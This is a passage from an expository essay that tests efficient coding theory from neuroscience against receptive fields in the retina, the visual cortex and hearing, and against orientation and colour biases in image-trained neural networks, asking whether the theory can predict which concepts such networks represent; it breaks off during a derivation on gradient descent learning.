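# Can efficient coding theory predict which concepts neural networks will represent?

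## Efficient coding and the question put to it

Efficient coding is a theory from neuroscience about why nerve cells respond to particular things. According to the theory, a system with limited resources should represent its usual inputs in the way that conveys the most useful information with the fewest resources. Researchers developed it to explain animal senses, and some have since applied it to artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind image recognition and chatbots. Nobody specifies which properties of the input such a network should represent; they emerge in training. The question is whether someone who knew the training data and the task could have used the theory to predict, before training, that a network would come to represent edges, the months of the year, or harm.

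The answer bears on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that the world supports low-dimensional summaries that many kinds of learners, including people, will come to use. It also matters for value learning, which aims to get an AI system to infer what people value and act on it. This would be easier if the system had already formed the concepts people use to state their values.

### Redundant signals

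Efficient coding theory starts from the observation that most of what reaches the senses can be predicted from the rest. Attneave (1954), in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, showed this with a guessing game. He divided a simple picture of an ink bottle on a desk into 4,000 cells, each white, black or brown, and had six people guess the colour of every cell, row by row, trying again until they were right. They made between 13 and 26 errors each, compared with the roughly 4,000 expected from blind guessing. Their errors fell mainly at edges, where the colour changes, and above all at corners, where an edge changes direction. Attneave estimated that the picture held between 34 and 156 bits of information (a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely) out of a possible 6,340, which made it at least 97.5 per cent redundant.

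Attneave admitted that the picture was contrived, but he thought it illustrated a general point, that a major job of perception is to describe the input in a more compact form than it arrives in. Someone looking at a cat averages over the hairs instead of taking in each one, and sees that the cat is furry. In this example limited capacity produces a familiar concept, and Attneave remarked that it was hard to say where this sort of perception stops and inductive reasoning begins.

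In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), the physiologist Horace Barlow applied the idea to the nervous system. He proposed that sensory relays, the junctions where one set of nerve cells passes signals to another, recode messages to reduce their redundancy while losing comparatively little information. In Barlow's version, the code economizes on nerve impulses, so common inputs should get outputs with few impulses, and rare inputs can get outputs with many.

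In Barlow's smallest example, fibres 1 and 2 enter a relay and fibres P and Q leave it. Both inputs fire rarely, and fibre 2 almost never fires without fibre 1. To use few impulses, the relay represents the most common event, silence on both inputs, by silence on P and Q. It represents the rarest event, fibre 2 firing alone, by an impulse on each. The other two events, fibre 1 alone and both inputs together, get one impulse apiece. However these two are assigned, one output fibre fires exactly when the inputs differ. This unexpected relation was not built in but follows from the frequencies of the events and the aim of using few impulses. Barlow pointed out that Ernst Mach and Karl Pearson had long before described concepts and laws of nature as devices for "economy of thought", which seemed to him the same idea.

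Forty years later, Barlow retracted part of this in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001). The two human optic nerves contain just over two million fibres, while the first visual area of the cortex has about a billion neurons, which would be strange if the aim were to compress the message. He now held that he and Attneave had been right about the importance of redundancy but wrong to stress compression. He argued that finding regularities in the input matters because they are knowledge about the world, and that the best way to code them depends heavily on what the animal will do with them. This dependence complicates every later attempt to derive a representation from input statistics alone.

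### Counting bits

The quantities in the theory come from Claude Shannon's information theory, and a small example is enough to introduce them. A source sends one of four messages, A, B, C or D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A code that ignores the probabilities needs two binary digits per message. A better one sends A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. The average length is then

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 digits.

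The *entropy* of the source, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the lower limit on the average length, in bits, of any code that the receiver can always decode. It measures how uncertain the receiver is before the message arrives. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Manookin and Rieke, 2023) puts the entropy of English at 4.7 bits per letter if all 26 letters were equally common, and 4.2 with their real frequencies.

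*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. Suppose a signal reports only whether the message was A. Half the time it was, and no uncertainty remains. The other half of the time, the message was B, C or D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 bits, so the signal carries 1.75 − 0.75 = 1 bit.

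Images and sounds arrive as long lists of numbers, and the simplest way to compress them uses *principal components*, the directions along which the data vary most, in order. If two neighbouring points in an image vary equally in brightness, with a correlation of 0.9, their sum accounts for 95 per cent of the total variance and their difference for 5 per cent. Keeping only the sum halves the data and loses only that 5 per cent. No linear method that keeps the same number of components gives a smaller squared error. But a direction with little variance can still be important. If the difference between the two points marked an object's edge, the method has discarded information a viewer needed.

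Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, put the thing needed into the calculation. Call the input X, its representation Z, and whatever one wants to predict Y. The best representation is the one that achieves

min I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term is the number of bits Z keeps about the input, which should be small. The second is the number of bits Z keeps about the target Y. The number β is the most bits about the input that one is willing to store for one bit about Y.

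In the four-message example, let Y be whether the message was A. With β = 2, a representation that keeps nothing scores 0, one that keeps the whole message scores 1.75 − 2 = −0.25, and the crude signal "A or not A" scores 1 − 2 = −1. The lowest score is best, so B, C and D merge into a single category. With β = 1/2, the crude signal scores +0.5, so keeping nothing is better. *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* (2026) shows that an empty representation is optimal for any β up to 1, because Z can never contain more information about Y than it contains about X. As β grows very large, every distinction that helps to predict Y becomes worth storing.

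Now let Y be whether the message was D. The best representation (again with β = 2) separates D and merges A, B and C, using about 0.54 bits. The categories have changed completely, although the inputs and their probabilities are the same as before. Tishby and his co-authors proved that, in general, inputs share a code word in the optimal solution to the extent that they support the same predictions about Y, however different they may otherwise be. This is probably the closest the theory comes to explaining what a concept is.

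### What a prediction needs

Efficient coding theory needs four things specified before it can make a prediction: the statistics of the inputs, what counts as useful information, the resource limit, and the kind of code allowed. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014), in *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations*, gave a similar list for nerve cells, with noise as a separate item. The general problem is intractable, they added, but solutions exist for particular choices.

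Usefulness is missing from their list because they treat all information about the stimulus as equally valuable. Manookin and Rieke call this both a strength and a weakness of information theory. It allows researchers to calculate information without knowing what it means, but some bits matter far more than others to an animal's survival. *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex* (Tesileanu, Piasini and Balasubramanian, 2022) says that studies of vision and hearing usually handle this problem by assuming that the circuit already selects useful data and asking only how it should divide its resources. That assumption may be reasonable for the first stages of sensory processing, but it is much less reasonable for concepts, where the selection is most of what we want to explain. For example, the relevant features of a speech recording depend on whether the task is to transcribe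 the words or recognise the speaker.

The resource limit can change the answer just as much, because nearly opposite codes can be efficient under different limits. *Principles of perceptual representation*, a textbook chapter, lists several limits on a nerve cell: its minimum and maximum firing rates, the fact that impulses come in whole numbers, and irreducible noise. If cells are the scarce resource, an efficient code keeps each one active about half the time. If impulses are scarce and cells are plentiful, an efficient code leaves nearly all the cells silent at any moment, which makes it a *sparse code*.

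Barlow counted 24 reversible codes for two fibres that are each on or off. For three fibres there are 40,320. No brain could search all the possible codes as the number of fibres grows, so heredity, chance and the difficulty of wiring must restrict which codes are permitted. The theory has to take this restriction as given.

With four settings to adjust, a researcher who has already seen the measurements can often find a combination that reproduces them. That combination is an explanation, perhaps a good one, but reproducing the measurements counts as prediction only if the researcher chose the settings before seeing them.

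### Presence, precision and arrangement

Predictions about a concept also vary in strength. The strongest are about *presence*, whether the system will represent the concept at all. Others are about *precision*, how finely the system will distinguish the concept's values, or *arrangement*, where the representation places the concept relative to others, for example whether the twelve months lie on a line or a circle.

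Efficient coding's cleanest mathematics is about precision. Ganguli and Simoncelli took a single quantity, such as the orientation of an edge, and asked how a fixed number of cells firing a fixed total number of impulses should cover its range. Under their assumptions, the density of cells should be proportional to how often each value occurs. A value that is twice as common gets twice as many cells, each tuned half as broadly, and the smallest detectable difference there is half as large. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) applies the same reasoning to how language models represent magnitudes.

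But orientation was an input to this calculation. The theory did not select it, so success at predicting how precisely a quantity is represented is weak evidence that the theory can predict whether a quantity is represented at all.

Mutual information stays the same under any reversible relabelling of the states of Z. The bottleneck objective can therefore favour a representation that keeps all twelve months distinct, but it does not determine whether December sits next to January or June. Predicting the layout requires a further assumption, for instance that later stages can read only simple combinations of activity, or that noise makes neighbouring states easy to confuse.

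### Features and concepts

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations (the numbers its units produce for a given input). A *concept* is a category or quantity that people can name or recognise, such as "month", "seven" or "harm". A feature may match a concept, but it doesn't have to. Barlow's output fibre that fires when its inputs differ represents a feature that is fairly awkward to describe, and a large network could have many features that no language has a word for. It could also spread one concept over several features.

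"Represents" is also ambiguous. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four conditions that people often conflate: an internal state carries information about something, the information is useful for the system's goals, it is in a format that later stages can use, and those stages do use it. The signals leaving the retina, for example, carry information about which object is in view, but they need much more processing before anything can act on that information. If some decoder can recover "harm" from a network's activations, that establishes only the first and weakest condition. It doesn't show whether the network's behaviour depends on the information, which is what matters for value learning.

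### Why artificial networks are a test

Barlow said that his ideas came from puzzling over experimental facts, so the theory's fit to nerve cells was never a wholly independent test of it. Artificial networks offer new cases to test, with more of the relevant conditions on record. A researcher studying an animal has to estimate what its ancestors saw and guess what was useful to them, whereas a network's training data are stored in files and its task is defined by a formula for the error that training reduces.

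The analogy is weakest on the resource limit. In ordinary training, the error includes no penalty for energy use, so a unit that is always active is penalized no more than a silent one. But a network's width is limited. Each layer has a fixed number of units, and whatever the later layers need must pass through them. If networks still arrive at the codes that the theory derived for nerve cells with limited energy, then energy was not essential to the argument, and the statistics of the input, the task and the limited width may be enough to produce those codes. The theory may depend on metabolic limits if networks arrive at different codes.

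*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that training for prediction alone leads to compression. It tracks an open language model with seven billion parameters through its training on next-word prediction. The model's representations first gained information about the text to come, then slowly lost information about the text already received, moving towards the limit at which every bit kept helps prediction. Smaller models struggled to compress in the later stage. Across six families of models, those closer to the limit tended to do better on benchmarks. These results add evidence from large models to a dispute over whether the compression stage is general. In earlier work on small networks, one group traced the stage to the type of unit used, and another found that networks can generalise without it.

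The result also concerns total amounts of information. Conklin and colleagues estimated the information from very short stretches of context, since longer ones rarely recur in the data, and summarised each model by the ratio of I(Z;Y) to I(X;Z). Two networks could have the same ratio but preserve different distinctions. For example, one could keep the month and drop the speaker's mood, while the other does the reverse. Testing whether the theory can predict that a network will represent a particular concept therefore requires examining the features themselves.

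## Receptive fields in the eye, the ear and the visual cortex

Researchers know the features of single sensory nerve cells best. A cell's *receptive field* is the pattern of input that makes it respond, and experimenters map it by recording the cell with an electrode while they present spots of light or bursts of sound. Efficient coding theory became well regarded because, in a few cases, researchers measured the statistics of natural scenes or sounds, calculated the best code for them, and got receptive fields close to those of real cells.

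### Response levels in the fly's eye

The simplest case is a single cell encoding a single quantity. Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, studied cells in the fly's compound eye that receive signals directly from the photoreceptors. These cells respond to contrast, the difference between the light at a point and the average light around it, divided by that average. Each cell has only a small number of distinguishable response levels. If it is too sensitive, strong contrasts all push it to its limits and produce indistinguishable responses. A cell that is not sensitive enough responds to ordinary contrasts with only a few levels in the middle of its range, so the other levels are rarely used.

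Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, sets out the derivation of the best compromise. In bright light the noise is small enough to ignore, so the contrast c fixes the response o, and the information the response carries is simply its entropy: I(c;o) = H(o) − H(o|c) = H(o). For a fixed number of levels, entropy is highest when every level is equally common. Equal shares of probability must therefore get equal shares of the response range, from 0 to o_max:

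do / o_max = p(c) dc.

Adding up from the lowest possible contrast, −1, gives

o(c) = o_max × ∫ p(c′) dc′, taken from −1 to c.

A cell's response to a contrast c should be proportional to the cumulative distribution at c, which is the fraction of natural contrasts below c. The slope of this distribution at c is the probability density p(c), so the cell is most sensitive to the contrasts that occur most often.

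Suppose a cell has eight response levels. Half of all contrasts lie between −0.2 and 0.2, a quarter between −1 and −0.2, and a quarter between 0.2 and 1, spread evenly within each range. If the cell uses all its levels equally often, the middle range gets four levels, each 0.1 wide, and each outer range gets two, each 0.4 wide. Contrasts in the middle range are four times as dense as those outside it, and the cell distinguishes them four times as finely. It conveys log₂ 8 = 3 bits per response. If its response instead rose in a straight line from −1 to 1, it would convey about 2.74 bits, because more than half of its responses would fall in the two middle levels.

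The rule holds only if all bits are worth the same. Suppose instead that the aim is to minimise the average squared error, which makes large mistakes count more than small ones. The squared error within a level grows with the square of its width w, so the best code minimises ∫ p(c) w(c)² dc for a fixed number of levels, ∫ dc / w(c). The solution makes w proportional to p to the power −1/3, so a contrast eight times as common gets only twice the precision. A real system that shows this weaker relation between precision and frequency may be optimised for a different aim rather than inefficient.

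Laughlin measured the distribution of contrasts by scanning horizontally across dry woodland and lakeside vegetation. He also recorded how the cells responded to sudden brightening and dimming around a steady background. The responses lay close to the cumulative curve of those contrasts. This is a fairly strict test because he derived the curve from the scenes and did not adjust it to fit the cells, though it depends on one choice, the size of the area over which he averaged the light to define contrast. As with orientation in Ganguli and Simoncelli's calculation, the theory assumed that the cell encodes contrast and predicted only how finely the cell would divide it.

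### Flattening the spectrum in the retina

A group of cells can also waste capacity by carrying the same information. Atick estimates that unequal letter frequencies make written English about 15 per cent redundant, while dependencies between letters add about 55 per cent. Dependencies are also the main source of redundancy in images, because neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness.

Take again the two neighbouring points with a correlation of 0.9, and let their brightnesses, c₁ and c₂, each have a variance of 1. Two cells can remove the redundancy by shrinking the sum and magnifying the difference until both vary equally. If the cells must also be mirror images of each other, the first has to compute

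1.94 c₁ − 1.22 c₂

and the second the same thing with the points exchanged. The two outputs are then uncorrelated. Light at a cell's own point excites it and light at the neighbouring point inhibits it.

This is a miniature version of what physiologists find in the retina. The ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, mostly have *centre-surround* receptive fields. Light in a small central spot excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the other way round.

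Atick and Redlich (1992), in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, extended the argument to whole images. Any image is a sum of striped gratings of different spatial frequencies f, where f is the number of stripes per degree of the visual field. David Field had found in 1987 that in natural scenes the power of the gratings falls as 1/f², so stripes ten times as fine have a hundredth of the power. A filter that multiplies the amplitude of each grating by K(f) multiplies its power by K(f)². For the output to have equal power at every frequency, K(f)² × 1/f² must be constant, so K(f) must rise in proportion to f. This operation is called *whitening*, because a signal with equal power at every frequency is called white. Different points in a white image are uncorrelated.

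The filter should not whiten at every frequency, because photons arrive at random, and the resulting noise has roughly the same power at all frequencies. Suppose the signal has 100 times the power of the noise at one stripe per degree. At ten stripes per degree the two are equal, and at thirty the noise is nine times stronger. A filter that kept rising with f would amplify the noise most where the signal is weakest. So the filter should rise at low frequencies, where the signal is stronger than the noise, and fall at high ones.

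Because the filter blocks very low frequencies, it barely responds to uniform light. Its positive and negative weights must therefore nearly cancel, so the receptive field needs an inhibitory region to balance the excitatory one. The cut-off at high frequencies keeps the filter from following very fine detail and sets the width of the receptive field's centre. In dim light, noise exceeds the signal at a lower frequency, so the filter should average the light across the receptive field instead of subtracting one region from the other. Recordings from cats and monkeys show this change as the light fades.

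Atick calculated a curve for each light level and compared the curves with measurements of the faintest gratings that people can see. He called the agreement a "parameter-free prediction". The calculation contains several constants, but he used the same values at every light level, so the shift in the curves between levels followed from the theory. Agreement with measurements of single cells was only qualitative, which Atick attributed to the simplifying assumption that all the cells have the same receptive field.

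Decorrelation alone permits endless codes, most of which look nothing like the retina's. In the two-point example, one cell could signal the sum and the other the difference, suitably scaled, and the outputs would be just as uncorrelated. Atick got centre-surround cells by also requiring that every cell do the same thing at a different place and draw only on nearby photoreceptors. The form of the cut-off needed a further assumption, and he admitted that it was unclear what principle determines that form in the retina.

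Efficient coding theory attributes the differences between the colour cells of primates and shallow-water fish to how correlated their receptor signals are. The sensitivities of the red and green receptors peak about 30 nanometres apart in macaque monkeys and about 90 apart in goldfish. The monkey's two signals are therefore more alike, so the difference between them is weaker and noise swamps it at a lower spatial frequency. Atick had to assume the correlations between colours in natural scenes because hardly anyone had measured them, so this is more a promising explanation than a test of the theory.

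Dan, Atick and Reid (1996), in *Efficient Coding of Natural Scenes in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus*, tested this more directly, in time rather than space. Natural scenes change mostly slowly, so their power also falls with temporal frequency, and an efficient code should flatten it. The researchers showed films, including *Casablanca*, to anaesthetised cats and recorded from the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the retina to the cortex. In 51 cells, the power of the responses between 3 and 15 cycles per second was nearly flat, varying by roughly 10 per cent on average. When they instead used a flickering control stimulus that was already white, the power of the responses rose with frequency and varied by about 50 per cent. Since the flat output depended on the input, the cells' filtering must be matched to natural scenes.

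The flattening failed below 3 cycles per second, which Dan and colleagues attributed to the cells' memory being shorter than 200 milliseconds. It also failed above 15 cycles per second, where noise removes the benefit of whitening. They recorded only from the type of cell that the theory was built on. Even so, this is one of the few cases in which the calculation was published before the measurement.

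The evidence for spatial whitening is weaker. Abbasi-Asl, Pehlevan and colleagues (2016), in *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace*, recorded from 152 ganglion cells in salamanders watching natural films. The cells' firing rates were less correlated than the scenes, but significant correlations remained, and their power spectrum fell less steeply than that of the scenes but was not flat. Graham, Chandler and Field (2006), in *Can the theory of "whitening" explain the center-surround properties*, had already argued that researchers were using the word "whitening" for two distinct hypotheses about this flattening. The retina seems to reduce redundancy, but the claim that it removes as much as noise allows has less support.

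### Sparse codes for images

Whitening uses only correlations between pairs of points, which cannot reveal an edge. An edge is a place where gratings of many frequencies line up, and the power spectrum records how strong each grating is but not where its stripes fall. Olshausen and Field demonstrated this in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996) with a picture of squiggly lines. They built a new image that matched the pairwise statistics of the original, and the lines disappeared. The lines came back when they instead matched the joint statistics of blocks of nine pixels.

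Principal components are also insensitive to the positions of the gratings in an image. Scrambling those positions destroys every edge but leaves the components looking the same. Principal components calculated on patches of natural photographs stretch across the whole patch, and most of them don't resemble the receptive field of any known cell in the cortex.

The cells to be explained were the *simple cells* of the primary visual cortex. A simple cell responds to a bar or edge at one place, at one orientation and within a limited range of widths. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, proposed that these cells form a sparse code. They described an image patch I(x,y) as a sum of patterns φᵢ(x,y), each multiplied by an activity aᵢ, and looked for the patterns that minimise

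E = Σ [I(x,y) − Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x,y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first sum runs over the points of the patch and compares the patch with its reconstruction, so it penalises lost information. The second sum runs over the units and penalises activity. S is a function such as |x| or log(1 + x²), σ is a scale, and λ sets how much accuracy the code gives up for sparseness. With S = |x|, σ = 1 and λ = 1, one unit active at strength 1 adds a penalty of 1, while two units active at 0.71 each add a total of 1.42, although the total squared activity is about the same. The penalty therefore favours patterns that can each account for much of an image alone.

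The formula contains no term for edges. The training images were ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The patterns began as random numbers, and the program alternated between two steps. For each patch, it found the activities that minimised E with the patterns held fixed. After every hundred patches, it adjusted the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. After about 400,000 presentations, the 192 patterns had settled into small oriented stripes at many positions, angles and widths.

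Two controls make this result more convincing. Olshausen and Field trained the program on artificial images made by adding up a few isolated pixels, or a few full-width gratings. It recovered pixels in the first case and gratings in the second, so the method is not inherently biased toward edges. The three choices of S they tried gave similar results, so the exact form of the penalty hardly matters. However, they had filtered the photographs to whiten them and remove the highest frequencies, much as Atick's model of the retina does, so the program was in effect modelling the next stage of processing.

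Unlike Laughlin's curve, this result predicts whether a property will be represented at all. The program learned to represent orientation from the photographs, without Olshausen and Field specifying it. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) examined the case where there are more patterns than input dimensions. The same idea is behind the sparse autoencoders that researchers now use to look for concepts inside language models.

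The match with real cells was good but inexact. The learned filters responded to frequencies spanning 1.1 octaves on average, so the highest was about 2.1 times the lowest. Simple cells respond over about 1.5 octaves, a ratio of 2.8. The filters were 1.3 times as long as wide, while simple cells' receptive fields are about twice as long as wide. Many cortical cells also respond to movement in one direction only, which a model trained on still photographs could not reproduce. Olshausen and Field listed this as a future challenge, along with the strongly nonlinear cells at later stages.

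### Codes for sound

If the argument is general, it should also apply to hearing. Each auditory nerve fibre responds to a band of frequencies, and the bands get wider as their central frequency rises. Lewicki (2002), in *Efficient coding of natural sounds*, used independent component analysis, a method closely related to sparse coding, to find filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. The best filters depended on the kind of sound. For animal calls they resembled a Fourier transform, which analyses every frequency over the same length of time. For environmental noises they resembled wavelets, which are shorter at higher frequencies. Only a combination of both kinds of sound gave filters whose bandwidths grew with frequency as the nerve fibres' do.

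Lewicki found that speech on its own produced filters that matched the auditory nerve. This partly answers the objection that the mixture of sounds is one more setting researchers can adjust to fit the data. Stilp and Assgari (2015) extended the speech result from American English to 14 languages.

The earlier model divided sound into fixed blocks and so handled timing badly. In *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters*, Smith and Lewicki (2004) instead represented a sound as a sum of short waveforms, each of which can start at any moment. Their program subtracts the waveform that best fits the sound, then the one that best fits what is left, and so on. It then adjusts the waveforms to reduce the remainder. After training on recorded English sentences, 30 initially random waveforms had become oscillations with a sharp start and a gradual decay. The responses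 of fibres in the cat's auditory nerve have the same lopsided shape. For 25 of the 30 waveforms, Smith and Lewicki found a recorded fibre whose response correlated with the waveform at more than 0.8.

They chose the closest fibre in each case and aligned the two curves by hand, which makes the match look somewhat better than it is. English may predict the hearing of cats because people evolved to speak in sounds that a mammal's ear codes well, as Lewicki had suggested. If so, speech has partly adapted to the ear, and the input statistics are not an independent starting point for the derivation. The same could be true, to a much greater degree, of text, which people wrote using concepts they already had.

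A model's filters could also match those of neurons even if its code does not. Olshausen's lecture slides, *Theory of efficient coding and inferential computation*, show recordings from auditory nerve fibres during a vowel. Fibres tuned to many frequencies fire in step with the pitch of the voice. He comments that this "doesn't really look like sparse coding".

### What came first, the cell or the calculation

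Most of these results explained cells that were already familiar. Atick compared his retinal filters with recordings from 1966 to 1974. Olshausen and Field cited descriptions of simple cells going back to 1968, and Smith and Lewicki used nerve recordings published in 1999. Their title says that the code "predicts" cochlear filters, in the sense that the program produced the filters without being fitted to them, although their shapes were already known.

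The history of simple cells shows why the order matters. Several groups had tried and failed to derive their receptive fields with principal components, also a respectable form of efficient coding. Researchers kept sparseness partly because it reproduced the receptive fields already measured. If those fields had been patterns as wide as the visual field, principal components would probably be the textbook success today. Olshausen and Field acknowledged this, and named the prediction of "heretofore unknown" receptive fields as a task for the future.

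A formula with two terms and a couple of constants produced 192 filters with the right general form, and adjusting λ could not have made it fit an arbitrary target, so these results are more than curve-fitting. But the researchers were free to choose among objectives, and anyone forecasting a new system needs to know how much that choice affects the prediction.

### When the objective or the noise changes

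Changing only the noise level can change which receptive fields are most efficient. Olshausen's slides present a model by Yan Karklin and Eero Simoncelli (2012) in which 100 simulated cells maximise the information they convey about image patches, minus a penalty for each impulse. With realistic noise, the best receptive fields were centre-surround, as in the retina. When the noise was close to zero, they were small and oriented, as in the cortex. In noisy conditions, the low-noise filters conveyed about ten fewer bits per image, or needed about 50 per cent more impulses to convey the same amount. So the retina and the cortex could both be efficient while using different codes for the same scenes, but predicting which code to expect requires knowing the noise level.

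The best code also depends on where noise enters. Tesileanu and colleagues explain that whitening is best when most of the noise arises in the cell's output, because amplifying a weak signal then lifts it above the noise. If the noise is already in the input, amplification raises signal and noise together, and the best code does nearly the opposite of whitening by concentrating gain on the signals that vary most. This second strategy fits how well people can tell visual textures apart, a task that depends on later stages of the visual system.

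Matthew Chalk, Olivier Marre and Gašper Tkačik (2018) brought several versions of the theory into a single framework and varied the objective. *Sensory cortex is optimized for prediction of future input* (Singer and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the contrasts they drew as between compressing the whole input and keeping only the part that helps to predict what comes next. These two objectives can favour entirely different signals. Suppose a scene contains a flicker with a variance of 9 that is random from one frame to the next, and a slow drift with a variance of 1. A cell that can send only one number should send the flicker if the aim is to reconstruct the present, since the flicker accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. If the aim is prediction, it should send the drift, because the flicker carries no information about the next frame. Chalk and his co-authors found that the best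 code (Z in the information bottleneck) changed with what it had to predict (Y). When noise is low, a code for the past always decorrelates its input, whereas a code for the future may either decorrelate it or make it more correlated, depending on the input's statistics.

Singer and colleagues tested the predictive version on natural film and sound. They trained a network with one hidden layer to predict the next frame of a film, 40 milliseconds ahead, from the previous seven. A similar network received 200 milliseconds of sound and predicted the next 15. The training penalised strong connections but not activity. Even so, the units trained on film came to respond to oriented edges at particular places. Many responded to moving edges, unlike the units in the still-image model. The units trained on sound responded to changes in loudness within bands of frequency.

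The clearest gain was in timing. Cells in the visual and auditory cortex give most weight to the most recent input. In the auditory cortex, a brief excitation is typically followed by a longer inhibition. Singer and colleagues compared their network with 114 recordings from the auditory areas of five ferrets and found the same asymmetry in both. A sparse coding model trained on the same sounds mostly produced patterns that were symmetrical in time. This is expected, because the last moment of a clip matters no more than any other when the goal is to reconstruct the whole clip.

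The researchers chose each network's settings in a way that makes the comparison harder to dismiss as fitting to the neural data. For the predictive network, they picked the number of units and penalty strength that gave the lowest prediction error on held-out sounds. For the sparse network, they picked the settings that made it most closely resemble the ferrets' cells, and it still matched the cells' timing less well. They also found that networks which predicted better had more realistic receptive fields. But they already knew that cells favour recent input when they proposed prediction as the objective, so that choice was not blind to the data.

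Sparse activity, statistical independence, low-noise information transfer and prediction of the next frame all lead to oriented edge filters when the input is natural images. Finding edge filters therefore hardly helps neuroscientists tell which of these objectives the cortex follows. But someone who expected a new vision system to represent edges would have been right under any of the four, and could have been fairly vague about its resource limits. Forecasting timing, or whether cells will be centre-surround or oriented, requires the right objective or the right noise level. Concepts such as "face" or "harm" depend on the selection of important signals, which Dan and colleagues expected to happen higher in the brain, so forecasting them is more likely to resemble forecasting timing than edges.

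## Orientation, colour and objects in image-trained networks

People and many other animals notice a small tilt more easily in a vertical or horizontal line than in a diagonal one. Vertical and horizontal edges are also the most common in natural scenes, and efficient coding theory explains the difference as a result of encoding common features more precisely. Artificial networks allow a stricter test of this explanation than animals do, because a researcher can rotate every training image and train the network again.

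### Tilted photographs and shifted colours

Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, examined three networks that had learned to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled pictures, into 1,000 categories. VGG16 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every place in the image. The third, a vision transformer, largely does without such filters. The researchers showed each network patches of stripes and measured how much the activity in each layer changed when they turned the stripes slightly. If yᵢ is the activity of unit i and θ is the angle of the stripes, the layer's sensitivity is

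D(θ) = Σ (∂yᵢ/∂θ)².

If every unit carried random noise with a variance of 1, D would equal the *Fisher information*, which limits how small a turn could be detected from the layer's activity. For example, if the activities of two units change by 0.3 and 0.4 per degree, D is 0.25 and the smallest detectable turn is roughly 1/√D, or 2 degrees.

All three networks were most sensitive near vertical and horizontal, especially in their deeper layers. The pattern was absent before training, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the trained weights. When they retrained convolutional networks on photographs tilted by 45 degrees, sensitivity fell at vertical and horizontal and rose at the diagonals, but some of the old bias remained. Benjamin and colleagues traced the remaining bias to the way such networks pool activity over overlapping patches of a square grid.

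Hue (position on the colour wheel) is a cleaner test than orientation, because a square grid doesn't favour any colour. ResNet18's sensitivity to hue followed the frequency of hues among ImageNet's pixels. When the researchers rotated every pixel's hue by 90 degrees and retrained the network, its sensitivity shifted to match the new frequencies.

These results come from single networks, but Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience*, had already run a similar experiment with four networks per condition. They trained VGG-16 networks on photographs that were upright or tilted by 22.5 or 45 degrees, with a soft circular mask hiding their straight borders. In each condition, the middle and deep layers became most sensitive near the orientations most common in the training set. The 22.5-degree result is especially useful because the square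 pixel grid gives no reason to expect a preference for that angle.

Henderson and Serences stated the prediction in advance and changed the supposed cause, which is better evidence than a match with cells that physiologists had already described. They also tested a more exact prediction, and it failed. If a layer maximised its information about orientation, Fisher information should be proportional to the square of each orientation's frequency. In the deep layers, Fisher information dipped at exactly the most common orientations and peaked about 5 degrees to either side. This happened because many units were narrowly tuned to exactly vertical or horizontal, and a unit's response hardly changes near the top of its tuning curve. A unit tuned to vertical is therefore good at detecting a vertical edge but poor at measuring a slight departure from vertical. Henderson and Serences suggest that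 detection may matter more for recognising objects. The image statistics predicted where the bias would be, but predicting its shape also required the right assumption about what the layer optimises.

### Why common features come first

Benjamin and colleagues doubted that limited resources could explain the bias in their networks, because these have no internal noise when in use and have layers with more units than the image has pixels. Networks of this kind can also memorise millions of images of random noise. Benjamin and colleagues proposed that the bias comes from *gradient descent*, the standard training method, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

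The mathematics comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which covers deep linear networks, where each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Several layers can compute no more than one could, but they learn differently. Saxe and colleagues assumed whitened inputs and split the relation between inputs and desired outputs into independent patterns. Each pattern has a strength s and pairs one direction in the input with one in the output. For example, a pattern might pair green pixels with the label "frog".

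To learn one pattern, a network with one hidden layer needs a weight a from the input to the hidden layer and a weight b from there to the output. The product u = ab is the amount of the pattern it has learned, and the error is proportional to (s − ab)². Gradient descent therefore changes a at the rate b(s − ab), and b at the rate a(s − ab). If both weights start out small and equal, then, with time in suitable units,

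du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Learning is slow at first because each weight's growth depends on the other weight, and both are tiny. While u is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s, so differences in strength have a large effect. Suppose two patterns have strengths 3 and 1 and both start at u = 0.001. By time 2, the network has learned 98 per cent of the stronger pattern and 5 per cent of the weaker one. By time 6, it has learned more than 99 per cent of each. Saxe and colleagues showed that learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s. They found similar curves in a nonlinear network on the same task, though they expected the similarity to depend on the task.

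Benjamin and colleagues applied the result to a linear network that only has to reproduce its input image. The perfect solution copies every principal component equally well, so any unevenness along the way must come from learning. With a single layer, the weight w on a component with variance λ follows

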